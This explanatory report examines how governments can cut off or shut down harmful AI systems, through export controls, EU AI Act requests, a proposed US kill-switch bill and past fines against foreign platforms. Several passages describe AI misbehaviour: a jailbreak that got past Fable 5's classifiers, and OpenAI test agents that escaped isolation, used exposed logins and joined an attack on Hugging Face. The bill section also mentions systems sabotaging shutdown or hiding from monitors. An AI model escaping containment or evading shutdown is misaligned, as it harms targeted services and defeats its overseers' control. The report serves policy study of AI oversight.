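# Containing harmful AI systems run by foreign or uncooperative developers

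## Which AI systems a state can and cannot reach

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn a request into an answer or an action. A model's operator runs it on computers and decides who may use it. The operator is often, but not always, the company that trained the model. A government that judges a model dangerous, say because it helps people break into hospital networks, may want an access cut-off, which stops people in one country from using a system that keeps running elsewhere, or a shutdown, which stops the system from running anywhere. Both are fairly simple to get from a local company that obeys the law, but much harder to get from a foreign operator or a local one that refuses.

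A state's reach also depends a good deal on how the developer released the model. A hosted model runs on servers that its operator chose. Users send it requests over the internet but never hold the weights, so the operator can switch the model off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on suitable hardware. Nobody can recall these copies, because each runs without any contact with the developer.

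### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In the easiest case so far, a government got two models taken offline in about nine hours. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released two hosted models built on the same underlying system. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of those blocks. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) trace the government's action to a call on 11 June about something else, in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials,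 who referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early that Friday in which the administration tried and failed to get the model withdrawn. A source at the company says officials called at 1 p.m. and demanded that it take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", without giving details of the threat. In both accounts, Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

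Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public rule-making. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick also warned of criminal and civil penalties. He relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Both grounds were new for such an order, and it is unsettled whether remote use of a hosted model is an export, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

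The order was formally aimed only at foreigners' access, but Anthropic had no reliable way of checking its users' nationality. A geoblock (refusing connections that appear to come from a given country) would not have satisfied the order either, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. By about 10 p.m. the company had taken both models offline for everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended this. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that night after realising what the letter meant in practice, and Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal.

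The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, complained that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the faults in it. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, held that the jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to either fix it or pull the model. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, sided with Anthropic and told Fortune (2026), "That is not a guardrail bypass."

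Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, at least eight in all, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. The government's case is harder to weigh because little of it is public. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments (S&P Global, 2026). The published evidence favours Anthropic on what this one technique made possible, but it does not settle how much damage a better jailbreak of the same model could do.

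The models came back in stages. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body) and the National Security Agency judged its first fixes inadequate. On 26 June Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He kept Fable 5 restricted and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

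The order worked so fast because Anthropic is an American company, which American courts can punish, and because it complied under protest. It also held the weights of both models on servers it controlled, so a single decision at headquarters cut off every user that night. An operator with that control can also cut off individual customers. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had done this some weeks earlier, ending one telecommunications firm's access to Mythos at the government's request. The June order still achieved somewhat less than a full shutdown, since Anthropic kept the weights and could restore the service within a day of the controls ending.

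### When the developer refuses

A domestic developer may refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic did earlier in the year in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued. The dispute is an imperfect precedent for a shutdown because the government wanted to use the models more, but it shows that when a domestic developer refuses, officials tend to use whatever powers the law gives them and the company tends to go to court.

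On 12 June the same company refused a request during the day and obeyed a legal order that night. If it had defied the order, the government could have asked an American court to compel it and, as a last resort, sent officers into an American data centre.

A state's own law can prevent it from containing an AI system at home. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer that had lost access to Fable 5, sued to have the directive struck down as beyond the department's powers. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also thinks the directive's legal basis is shaky. Few governments have written rules better suited to stopping an AI system. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. Congress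 has a shutdown bill before it but has not passed one. If a domestic developer refuses to comply, the state may therefore be delayed for months or lose in court, but the servers and the people who run them remain within its reach.

### When the developer is abroad

Whether a state can reach a developer in another country depends on two kinds of jurisdiction. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make binding rules, including rules about what people do abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience through police, prosecutors and courts. The classic statement of the difference comes from the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish collier on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where the authorities asked the French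 officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France objected that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the question to the Permanent Court, which found for Turkey.

*Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (Van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) draws two rules from the judgment. International law does not generally forbid a state to apply its laws to conduct abroad. But a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. Turkey could try Demons because he had come ashore in Turkey. If the *Lotus* had sailed to Marseille instead, Turkish law would still have covered the eight deaths, but Turkey would have had no defendant to try.

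States have less freedom to make laws about conduct abroad than they did in 1927. A state now needs a link to the conduct it regulates, for example that the act began or ended on its territory, that the offender or victim is its national, or that the act threatens its vital interests. Many states also accept substantial effects at home as a link, mainly in economic law. This requirement is not much of an obstacle with AI, because a model that breaks into computers in a country or serves paying customers there has an evident connection with it. The European Union already applies its data-protection law to companies anywhere that process its residents' data.

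The bar on enforcement abroad has held up better. Van Benthem and colleagues restate it as a requirement that the state where the enforcement would take place must consent. States observe the rule partly out of self-interest, since a government that sends officers to switch off a server abroad has little ground for complaint when foreign officers switch off one of its own. Police have strained the rule somewhat by remotely copying evidence from foreign servers, but switching a server off is more intrusive than reading it.

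A state's power over a foreign developer depends on what the developer has within the state's borders. Anthropic is foreign to Britain but has customers and contracts there. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, mentions British lawmakers' complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Anthropic's Fable 5 when it became unavailable. If a British regulator had wanted the model out of Britain, it could have acted on those customers and contracts. It could not have switched the model off for the rest of the world, and whether Anthropic did so at its request would have depended on how much the British market was worth to the company.

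Suppose the developer is ten engineers who rent servers in their own country, take payment in cryptocurrency and never travel to Britain. A British court could still declare their conduct a crime and fine them, but it would have nobody to arrest and nothing to seize unless their home government agreed to help or a firm they relied on did business in Britain.

The home government may also have reasons to refuse. When Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, the approved users were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Another government that saw Mythos 5 as a threat to its own networks would have had to ask Washington to switch off a tool it had just cleared for American defenders. The request would very likely have failed, and a state that went after the company anyway would have ended up in a dispute with the United States. France reacted in a similar but milder way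 to the arrest of Demons, protesting and trying to get his case moved to French courts.

A state may have no single operator it can order to shut down an open-weight model. More than a hundred security specialists signed a letter against the June directive, and according to SC Media they named Kimi 2.7, an open-source model from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models with abilities similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic's tests support this for the tasks in Amazon's report. So during the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable, anyone with a copy of Kimi and the hardware to run it could still perform the tasks that had alarmed the White House. An order to Moonshot, even one backed by Beijing, could close the company's service and stop it from distributing the weights, but each person who already had a copy would be a separate operator.

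Maldonado concludes that before a government restricts an American hosted model, it should show that the capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. This is a sensible test of whether an order will do any good, but it may be too strict as a requirement. A restriction can still help if the available substitutes are weaker, and a delay of a few months can give defenders useful time to patch their software.

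### Why an access cut-off does not stop an attack

An access cut-off stops people from using a system, so it helps when their own use causes the harm, as with a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. It does not stop a system that attacks from outside. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) were supposed to stay isolated from one another and from the internet. They found a way to communicate and got out of the test environment, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, as Perez recounts from the later technical reports. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) adds that the agents used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available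 services along the way.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model involved in the attack on Hugging Face was a pre-release one, so there was no public access to cut off. Both companies are American, but if OpenAI had been foreign, barring every US resident from its products would not have stopped the attack. The agents were sending traffic to Hugging Face's machines, which did not require anyone at Hugging Face to have an OpenAI account. For the same reason, such a ban would not stop an attack in which a criminal abroad directs the model.

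A state under attack from an unidentified AI system has to find the operator before it can order a shutdown or ask another government to order one. Until then, it has to rely on defending the targets and filtering the traffic. Hugging Face's own security staff and software, for example, ended an intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department knew which company to write to and had its result by the end of the day.

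### What a running system depends on

A state that cannot compel an AI system's operator may still be able to compel its intermediaries, the companies the operator relies on to run the system, collect payment or reach users. Many intermediaries do business in more countries than the developer does. For example, Anthropic sells Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own website, and Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

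| What the system needs | Who usually controls it | Measures that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Cloud companies, data-centre owners | Ending the hosting; disrupting the machines remotely |
| Chips | Chip makers and suppliers | Export-control listings |
| Money | Banks, payment firms, investors, customers | Fines; financial sanctions |
| Network routes | Internet providers | Blocking traffic at the network level |
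| Distribution | App stores, sites that host weights | Market bans; removal of apps and downloads |
| People | The developer and its home state | Pressure on staff within reach; requests to the home state |

These needs differ in how soon their loss takes effect and in which of the two aims it serves. A hosted model stops when its last server does, so cutting off the servers can shut it down if the operator has no others to move to. Blocking network routes or removing an app can also take effect quickly, but only for users in the country that does it. Chips already in a data centre keep working after a supplier stops selling, so an export ban mostly limits growth and replacement. Losing revenue and staff weakens an operator over months, unless its government or investors make up for the losses.

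Agents complicate this further, because one agent may combine a model from one company with another company's servers and a third party's passwords. Perez argues that this divides control so much that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model is difficult to control because its user depends on so few others. The user already has the file and the chips, and can run the model without an app store, payment to the developer or, for many purposes, an internet connection.

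## Shutdown orders and fines against developers abroad

The simplest measure against a foreign developer is to order it to stop and fine it if it doesn't. A state can usually pass a law allowing this without much trouble, but making a company abroad obey or pay is harder. The European Union has been able to enforce its power of this kind over AI models only since August 2026, and the American version is still a bill. The best evidence on what happens when a company refuses therefore comes from older laws, especially Britain's attempts to fine foreign websites.

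### The EU's power to request a withdrawal

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. The European Commission supervises the companies that provide these models and has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

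Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before releasing a general-purpose model there. According to Friedl's guide for the law firm Taylor Wessing, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps it for at least ten years, hands it over on a reasoned request and cooperates with the authorities in any action they take on the model. This gives the Commission a contact in the EU, but not one who controls the servers. A representative who thinks the provider is breaking the rules must also end the mandate and tell the authorities why, so a developer that openly defies the Commission will probably lose its representative just as the dispute becomes serious.

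Friedl notes that providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not appoint a representative. This exemption, in Article 54, does not cover models that present "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In practice, a foreign company that publishes the weights of a very large model still needs a representative.

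The order comes under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*, consolidated text). A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", as all requests must be. The AI Office, which does this work inside the Commission, may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model then offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Article 93 sets no deadline for any of these steps.

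Although the law calls this a "request", a provider that does not comply faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Perez points out. A company with offices and bank accounts in Europe has to take this risk seriously.

The Commission's power covers only the model's availability on the EU market, so a developer could comply fully by turning away European customers and serving everyone else as before. National authorities can separately order the operator of an AI system that breaks the rules to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days, and must restrict the system themselves if the operator does nothing. This power also covers only availability on a market. The Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but it gives control of the button to the people using the system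 and doesn't allow any public authority to press it.

Perez surveyed forty instruments and found few binding requirements to stop an AI system. Article 93, though limited, is the only one of these that applies to a general-purpose model rather than to a product or service built on it. China's two sets of rules let regulators suspend a service. Vietnam's law allows suspension or recall after a serious incident. In Korea, any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. None of the forty instruments deals with the servers, chips or electricity supply that a deployed system depends on.

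Perez says his list is probably incomplete, and he leaves out laws on older activities, such as vehicle codes, that now cover AI. The Commerce Department used export-control law to stop Fable 5, and a count of AI instruments does not include that law. His survey gives a fair picture of how little legislators have written for this purpose, but it understates the powers a determined government can find in its existing law.

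### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. It covers companies that operate a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or "other similar mechanism", and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. These companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down.

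The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The term also covers sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding what it is doing from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A loss-of-control scenario counts regardless of how much harm it causes, so the Secretary would have a good deal of discretion. Incidents during structured testing do not count.

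The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then orders action in proportion to the incident. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and usage records, warn its users where it can and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance, with a site visit if necessary. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. At the maximum rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's income from the system in 25 days.

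On the public facts, the bill would not have authorised the June order against Anthropic, because officials were worried about what users might do with Fable 5 and no covered incident had occurred. It might not have covered July's attack on Hugging Face either. OpenAI could have argued that its agents were in a structured test and that it had not offered the pre-release model to anyone. The department would presumably have answered that the test stopped being structured once the agents got out. A developer that means to do harm is a harder case, because the bill's definitions largely cover conduct that a developer or operator did not intend. A company that deliberately used its model to attack foreign hospitals might therefore not have caused a covered incident.

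The bill would cover a large foreign company with no assets in the United States, because the definition does not require an American office, server or customer, and the $500 million need not come from Americans. The Secretary could send the company an order and fine it $20 million a day, and the Attorney General could sue it in an American court. But the bill allows investigations abroad only where they are "consistent with applicable law", which in practice means that the host state would have to let the inspectors in. Unlike the EU, it does not require foreign companies to appoint a representative, and it gives the Secretary no power over the cloud companies, banks or app stores that the company depends on. A company that earns $500 million from AI probably has some American business, and may comply to avoid losing it. The bill would not cover the ten engineers with rented servers, because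 they earn too little.

A company that only publishes weights probably falls outside it too. Such a company does not run the model for anyone, its download page is hard to describe as similar to a hosted service, and free downloads bring in little revenue. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year, taking into account how developers release their weights, so a later rule could cover such companies. An order would still not reach copies people had already downloaded.

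Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. According to Perez, by early October it had one cosponsor and had gone to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity. It lapses unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

### Is legal authority what is missing?

To support the case for new stopping powers, Perez analysed 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified each case under rules he had fixed beforehand. After he removed cases in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them (about 80%), nothing stopped the system. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, while government agencies stopped the system in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system stopped it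 in only 32.

He found that in 340 of the 972 cases somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody was in a position to carry it out. The obstacle was legal in 506 of those, because the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to compel their use. For systems that act on their own, the obstacle was technical in 30 of 35 cases.

These numbers are uncertain. The two models agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop had been feasible, and when Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. The database contains only reported harms, so it tends to miss dangerous systems that somebody stopped quietly and in time. The legal share also depends heavily on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, which he made on the ground that a duty and a remedy that works across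 borders were lacking.

That last choice matters for foreign developers because it puts a state with no law against a system in the same "legal" column as a state with a law it cannot enforce abroad. New legislation would help the first state but do little for the second.

### Why courts seldom collect another state's fines

To collect a fine from a company with no local assets, a regulator usually has to ask a court in a country where the company does have assets. Courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes, such as a debt that one firm owes another. They seldom enforce foreign fines, because doing so would mean using their powers to carry out another government's policy. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the American rule in 1825, in the slave-ship case *The Antelope*: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." English courts take much the same view and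 would normally refuse to collect a fine for an American regulator. States can agree otherwise by treaty.

Disputes over fines against foreign developers can last years, as with Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search tool from photographs on public websites. Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Britain's Information Commissioner fined it about £7.5 million in May 2022. Clearview argued that British data-protection law did not apply to its work for foreign police and security agencies, and a tribunal agreed in 2023. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, more than three years after the fine, and sent the case back. Its ruling established that the law covered Clearview but gave American courts no new reason to collect the fine.

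The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable, and in October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Even if a company has no assets in Europe, its directors may travel there, and police could then arrest them.

### Ofcom's unpaid fines

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has the fullest published record of trying to fine foreign internet companies. It enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires websites with British users to assess the risk of illegal content and keep children away from pornography, among other duties. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

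Under the process described in Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026), a company gets at least 28 days to pay. If it doesn't pay and has assets in Britain, Ofcom gets a court judgment for the debt and can send bailiffs to seize them. If it has no assets there, Ofcom has to work with foreign police and private investigators to find people and property, and then hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment. Some companies have arranged their affairs to make this difficult. AVS Group, which runs 18 adult websites and owes £1.05 million, is registered at a virtual mailbox in Belize, according to City AM's *Ofcom flexes Online Safety Act with ignored fine*.

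The best-known refusal is by 4chan, an American message board where people post anonymously. It told advertisers that about 7% of its more than 20 million monthly visitors were British, which was enough for Ofcom to decide that the Act applied. Ofcom demanded the site's risk assessment in April 2025, did not receive it, and fined 4chan £20,000 later that year. On 19 March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for failing to check users' ages, and gave the site two weeks to comply before daily penalties of up to £800 could begin. In June, RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) noted that the site appeared to have done nothing.

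According to a widely repeated figure, Ofcom had collected £55,000 of about £3 million in fines. The figure seems to come from *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, an early 2026 report by Hoddinott and Storey for the radio station LBC. Ofcom's enforcement director, Suzanne Cater, told them that Ofcom had issued about six penalties and that one company had paid. LBC understood this to be Itai Tech, which ran a site that made fake nude images. The company owed £50,000, plus £5,000 for ignoring a request for information. Comparing the two amounts was a little unfair at the time, because two of the six companies were still within their 28-day deadline and two of the other penalties were interim ones in unfinished investigations.

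The proportion of fines paid, however, has hardly changed with time. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee dated 6 October, reports 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the fines by value. Fines are hard to enforce against most of these companies. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) shows that by the end of June, nine of those it had fined were either outside Britain or did not say where they were.

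An unpaid fine can still lead a site to block British users. Two weeks after the letter, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave evidence to a Commons committee. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) cites a report of the session by the political website Guido Fawkes, which said that of the nine that had not paid, four had geoblocked Britain and three were running unchanged. AVS is probably one of the remaining two, since Cater said that it had brought in age checks without paying. The four geoblocks were voluntary and did not shut the sites down elsewhere, and Ofcom says plainly that neither it nor the British courts can close a website worldwide.

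These numbers also reflect a selection effect, because a regulator mostly fines the companies that would not cooperate. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, says that Ofcom has sent orders to roughly 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer and wants Ofcom to fail, so he has little reason to exaggerate how many obeyed. This suggests that an order would work on most foreign AI developers that want customers in the country, and would work worst on operators that have no business there to protect or that intend the harm.

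Ofcom cannot currently ask a court to block a site just because it has left a fine unpaid; the site must still be breaking its safety duties. Griffiths suggests that Parliament change this. He also suggests letting Ofcom order a provider to take interim action in urgent cases, since going to court is slow. That would save time with a company that obeys orders, but it would not give 4chan any new reason to comply.

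### Lawsuits and retaliation

A foreign company can also sue the regulator. On 27 August 2025, 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, asked a federal court in Washington to declare that Ofcom could not enforce the Act against them. Ofcom replied that it was part of a foreign state and so immune from suit. Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed and dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. In the passages reprinted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), he took no view on whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights, and found that the companies were trying to use American courts "as a sword" rather than a shield.

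The judge also wrote that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and gave the example of a British judgment that a court in the same district refused to enforce in 1995 on free-speech grounds. They may also refuse to enforce a foreign penalty simply because it is a penalty. These remarks were not needed for the decision and do not bind later courts, but they leave Ofcom with little reason to try to collect its fines in the United States. Dawes told the Commons committee that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point when "we won't be able to recover that money."

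Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom. According to Byrne, either bill would let Americans sue foreign regulators over orders they regard as censorship. An agency that fined an American company could then be sued for damages and risk losing its property in the United States.

The US government has also acted against individuals. Just before Christmas 2025, the State Department imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and on several campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex". Kaye (2026), a law professor and former UN investigator on freedom of expression, rejects the charge in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*, arguing that European law does not single out viewpoints. The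 European Commission condemned the restrictions and said it would defend its right to regulate, "swiftly and decisively" if needed. Ofcom maintains that any company serving people in Britain must follow British law, wherever it is based. The State Department had earlier announced a broader policy of refusing visas to people who work in content moderation and fact-checking. Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026) reports that a US court ruled against that policy in 2026.

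So far this dispute has been about speech. The US government might react differently to a request to withdraw a model that was breaking into hospital networks, since it has itself taken Fable 5 offline. But an AI Act fine would be easiest to collect from large American companies with offices and data centres in Europe, and their government is also the most likely to retaliate.

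## Pressure on staff, offices and assets within reach

Ofcom could not make 4chan pay because 4chan had neither money nor people in Britain. A company with even a small office in a country is easier to pressure. Local courts can fine it, freeze its bank account, search its computers and summon its staff. A sales team in Paris usually can't switch off servers in Texas, but managers at headquarters may comply to protect their colleagues, their money or their access to the market. The pressure is stronger on a domestic developer, which has more to lose.

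### Forcing a domestic developer to stop

If an American company refuses to switch off a hosted model that is breaking into hospital networks, the fastest civil remedy is a temporary restraining order. A federal judge can issue one within hours, without hearing from the company, if sworn statements show that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. To keep the model off for longer, the government needs a preliminary injunction, which requires a hearing and evidence that the government will probably win the case.

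The government also needs a law that the company is breaking. Perez points out that state AI laws mostly require reports and assessments. So unless Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act, government lawyers would have to rely on older laws, such as the one against breaking into computers.

If the company ignores the order, the judge can, on clear and convincing evidence, hold it in civil contempt and fine it for each day it fails to comply. In early 2023 Twitter (now X) delayed handing over data from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant because it objected to an order not to tell him about the warrant. The judge set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling daily. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. The fine for the twentieth day alone would have been about $26 billion. A judge would probably intervene long before then, but contempt fines can exceed a company's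 profits within weeks.

If a company still refuses to comply or hides what it is doing, prosecutors can ask for a search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that a place contains evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. A judge can sign it the same day, and agents normally have 14 days to carry it out. They may seize servers, although a large model can run on thousands of chips in several buildings that also serve other customers. A June 2026 executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Perez notes that this power helps only after somebody has committed the crime.

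Police can arrest a company's officers if there is probable cause that they personally committed a crime. A judge can also jail a person for contempt until they obey, but some people would rather stay in jail. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, spent more than four years there for failing to decrypt two hard drives. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that the law allowed only 18 months, and he was released without unlocking the drives.

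An uncooperative developer can also withhold its passwords, but cutting the power to a server doesn't require them. The passwords matter more if officials want to suspend one customer or read the logs to find out what the model did. Officials would find it harder to do without the company's knowledge of where copies are running. Cloud companies can identify the servers that a developer rents from them, but if an engineer has copied the weights to a private machine abroad, that engineer may be the only person who knows about the copy.

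Staff may also be the only people who know how to shut the system down safely. Perez compares some stops to shutting down a chemical plant, where the steps have to come in the right order. An AI system that controls machinery could do damage if officers just unplugged it. None of the binding rules he found fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart. He proposes requiring companies to maintain a way to stop an agentic system at each site where it can be halted, and giving supervisors an enforceable right to the evidence they need.

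Imposing such duties in advance makes sense because it is unclear how far American courts can make engineers build something new in an emergency. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the demand after finding another way in.

### Brazil against X

In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court put pressure on X, Elon Musk's social network, through its small Brazilian office and then through another of Musk's companies. Justice Alexandre de Moraes was investigating online groups he suspected of obstructing inquiries and attempting a coup. On 7 August he ordered X to block several profiles within two hours or pay R$50,000 (about $8,900) a day, according to A Gazeta do Acre (2024). Google and Meta also received orders and obeyed them. According to Tech Policy Press, the order to X covered seven accounts that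 people had used to intimidate a federal officer, and X's fines rose to $26,000 a day as it continued to refuse.

On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office but kept the service running. It said it was protecting its employees from Moraes, who had threatened to jail them, Diario de Los Andes reports. Moraes saw the closure as a way to avoid court papers, and Greater Kashmir quotes his complaint about the "disappearance of its legal representatives". An advisory council of Brazil's Congress, the Conselho de Comunicação Social, called the closure an abusive attempt to escape the law.

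The court tried to seize X's assets in Brazil. Moraes then froze the bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, which had about 215,000 active lines in the country. He treated the two companies as a single economic group, so that Starlink's money could pay X's fines. Starlink appealed on 30 August, arguing that it had no part in the case, but another justice, Cristiano Zanin, rejected the appeal.

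Brazilian law requires X to have a legal representative, and Moraes gave Musk 24 hours to name a new one. X no longer had an office in Brazil to receive the order, so the court published it on X on 28 August, in reply to the company's post about leaving (Brasil de Fato, *Is it the end?*, 2024). Musk did not appoint anyone, and on 30 August Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil until it obeyed the court's orders, paid its fines and named a representative. Anyone who reached X through a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, risked a fine of R$50,000 a day.

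Internet providers acted quickly, and X was already failing to load the next morning (Poynter, 2024). The suspension affected 20 million Brazilian users, according to Fortune (2024). A panel of the court upheld it unanimously on 2 September. Starlink at first refused to block X but had given in by 4 September, as Carvalho (2024) reports in *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil*.

The court released both companies' accounts on 13 September, after their banks transferred R$18.35 million (just over $3 million) to the government. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Supreme Court Decision Lifting Blocking of Starlink and X Accounts* notes that the companies had not appealed an earlier decision in the matter.

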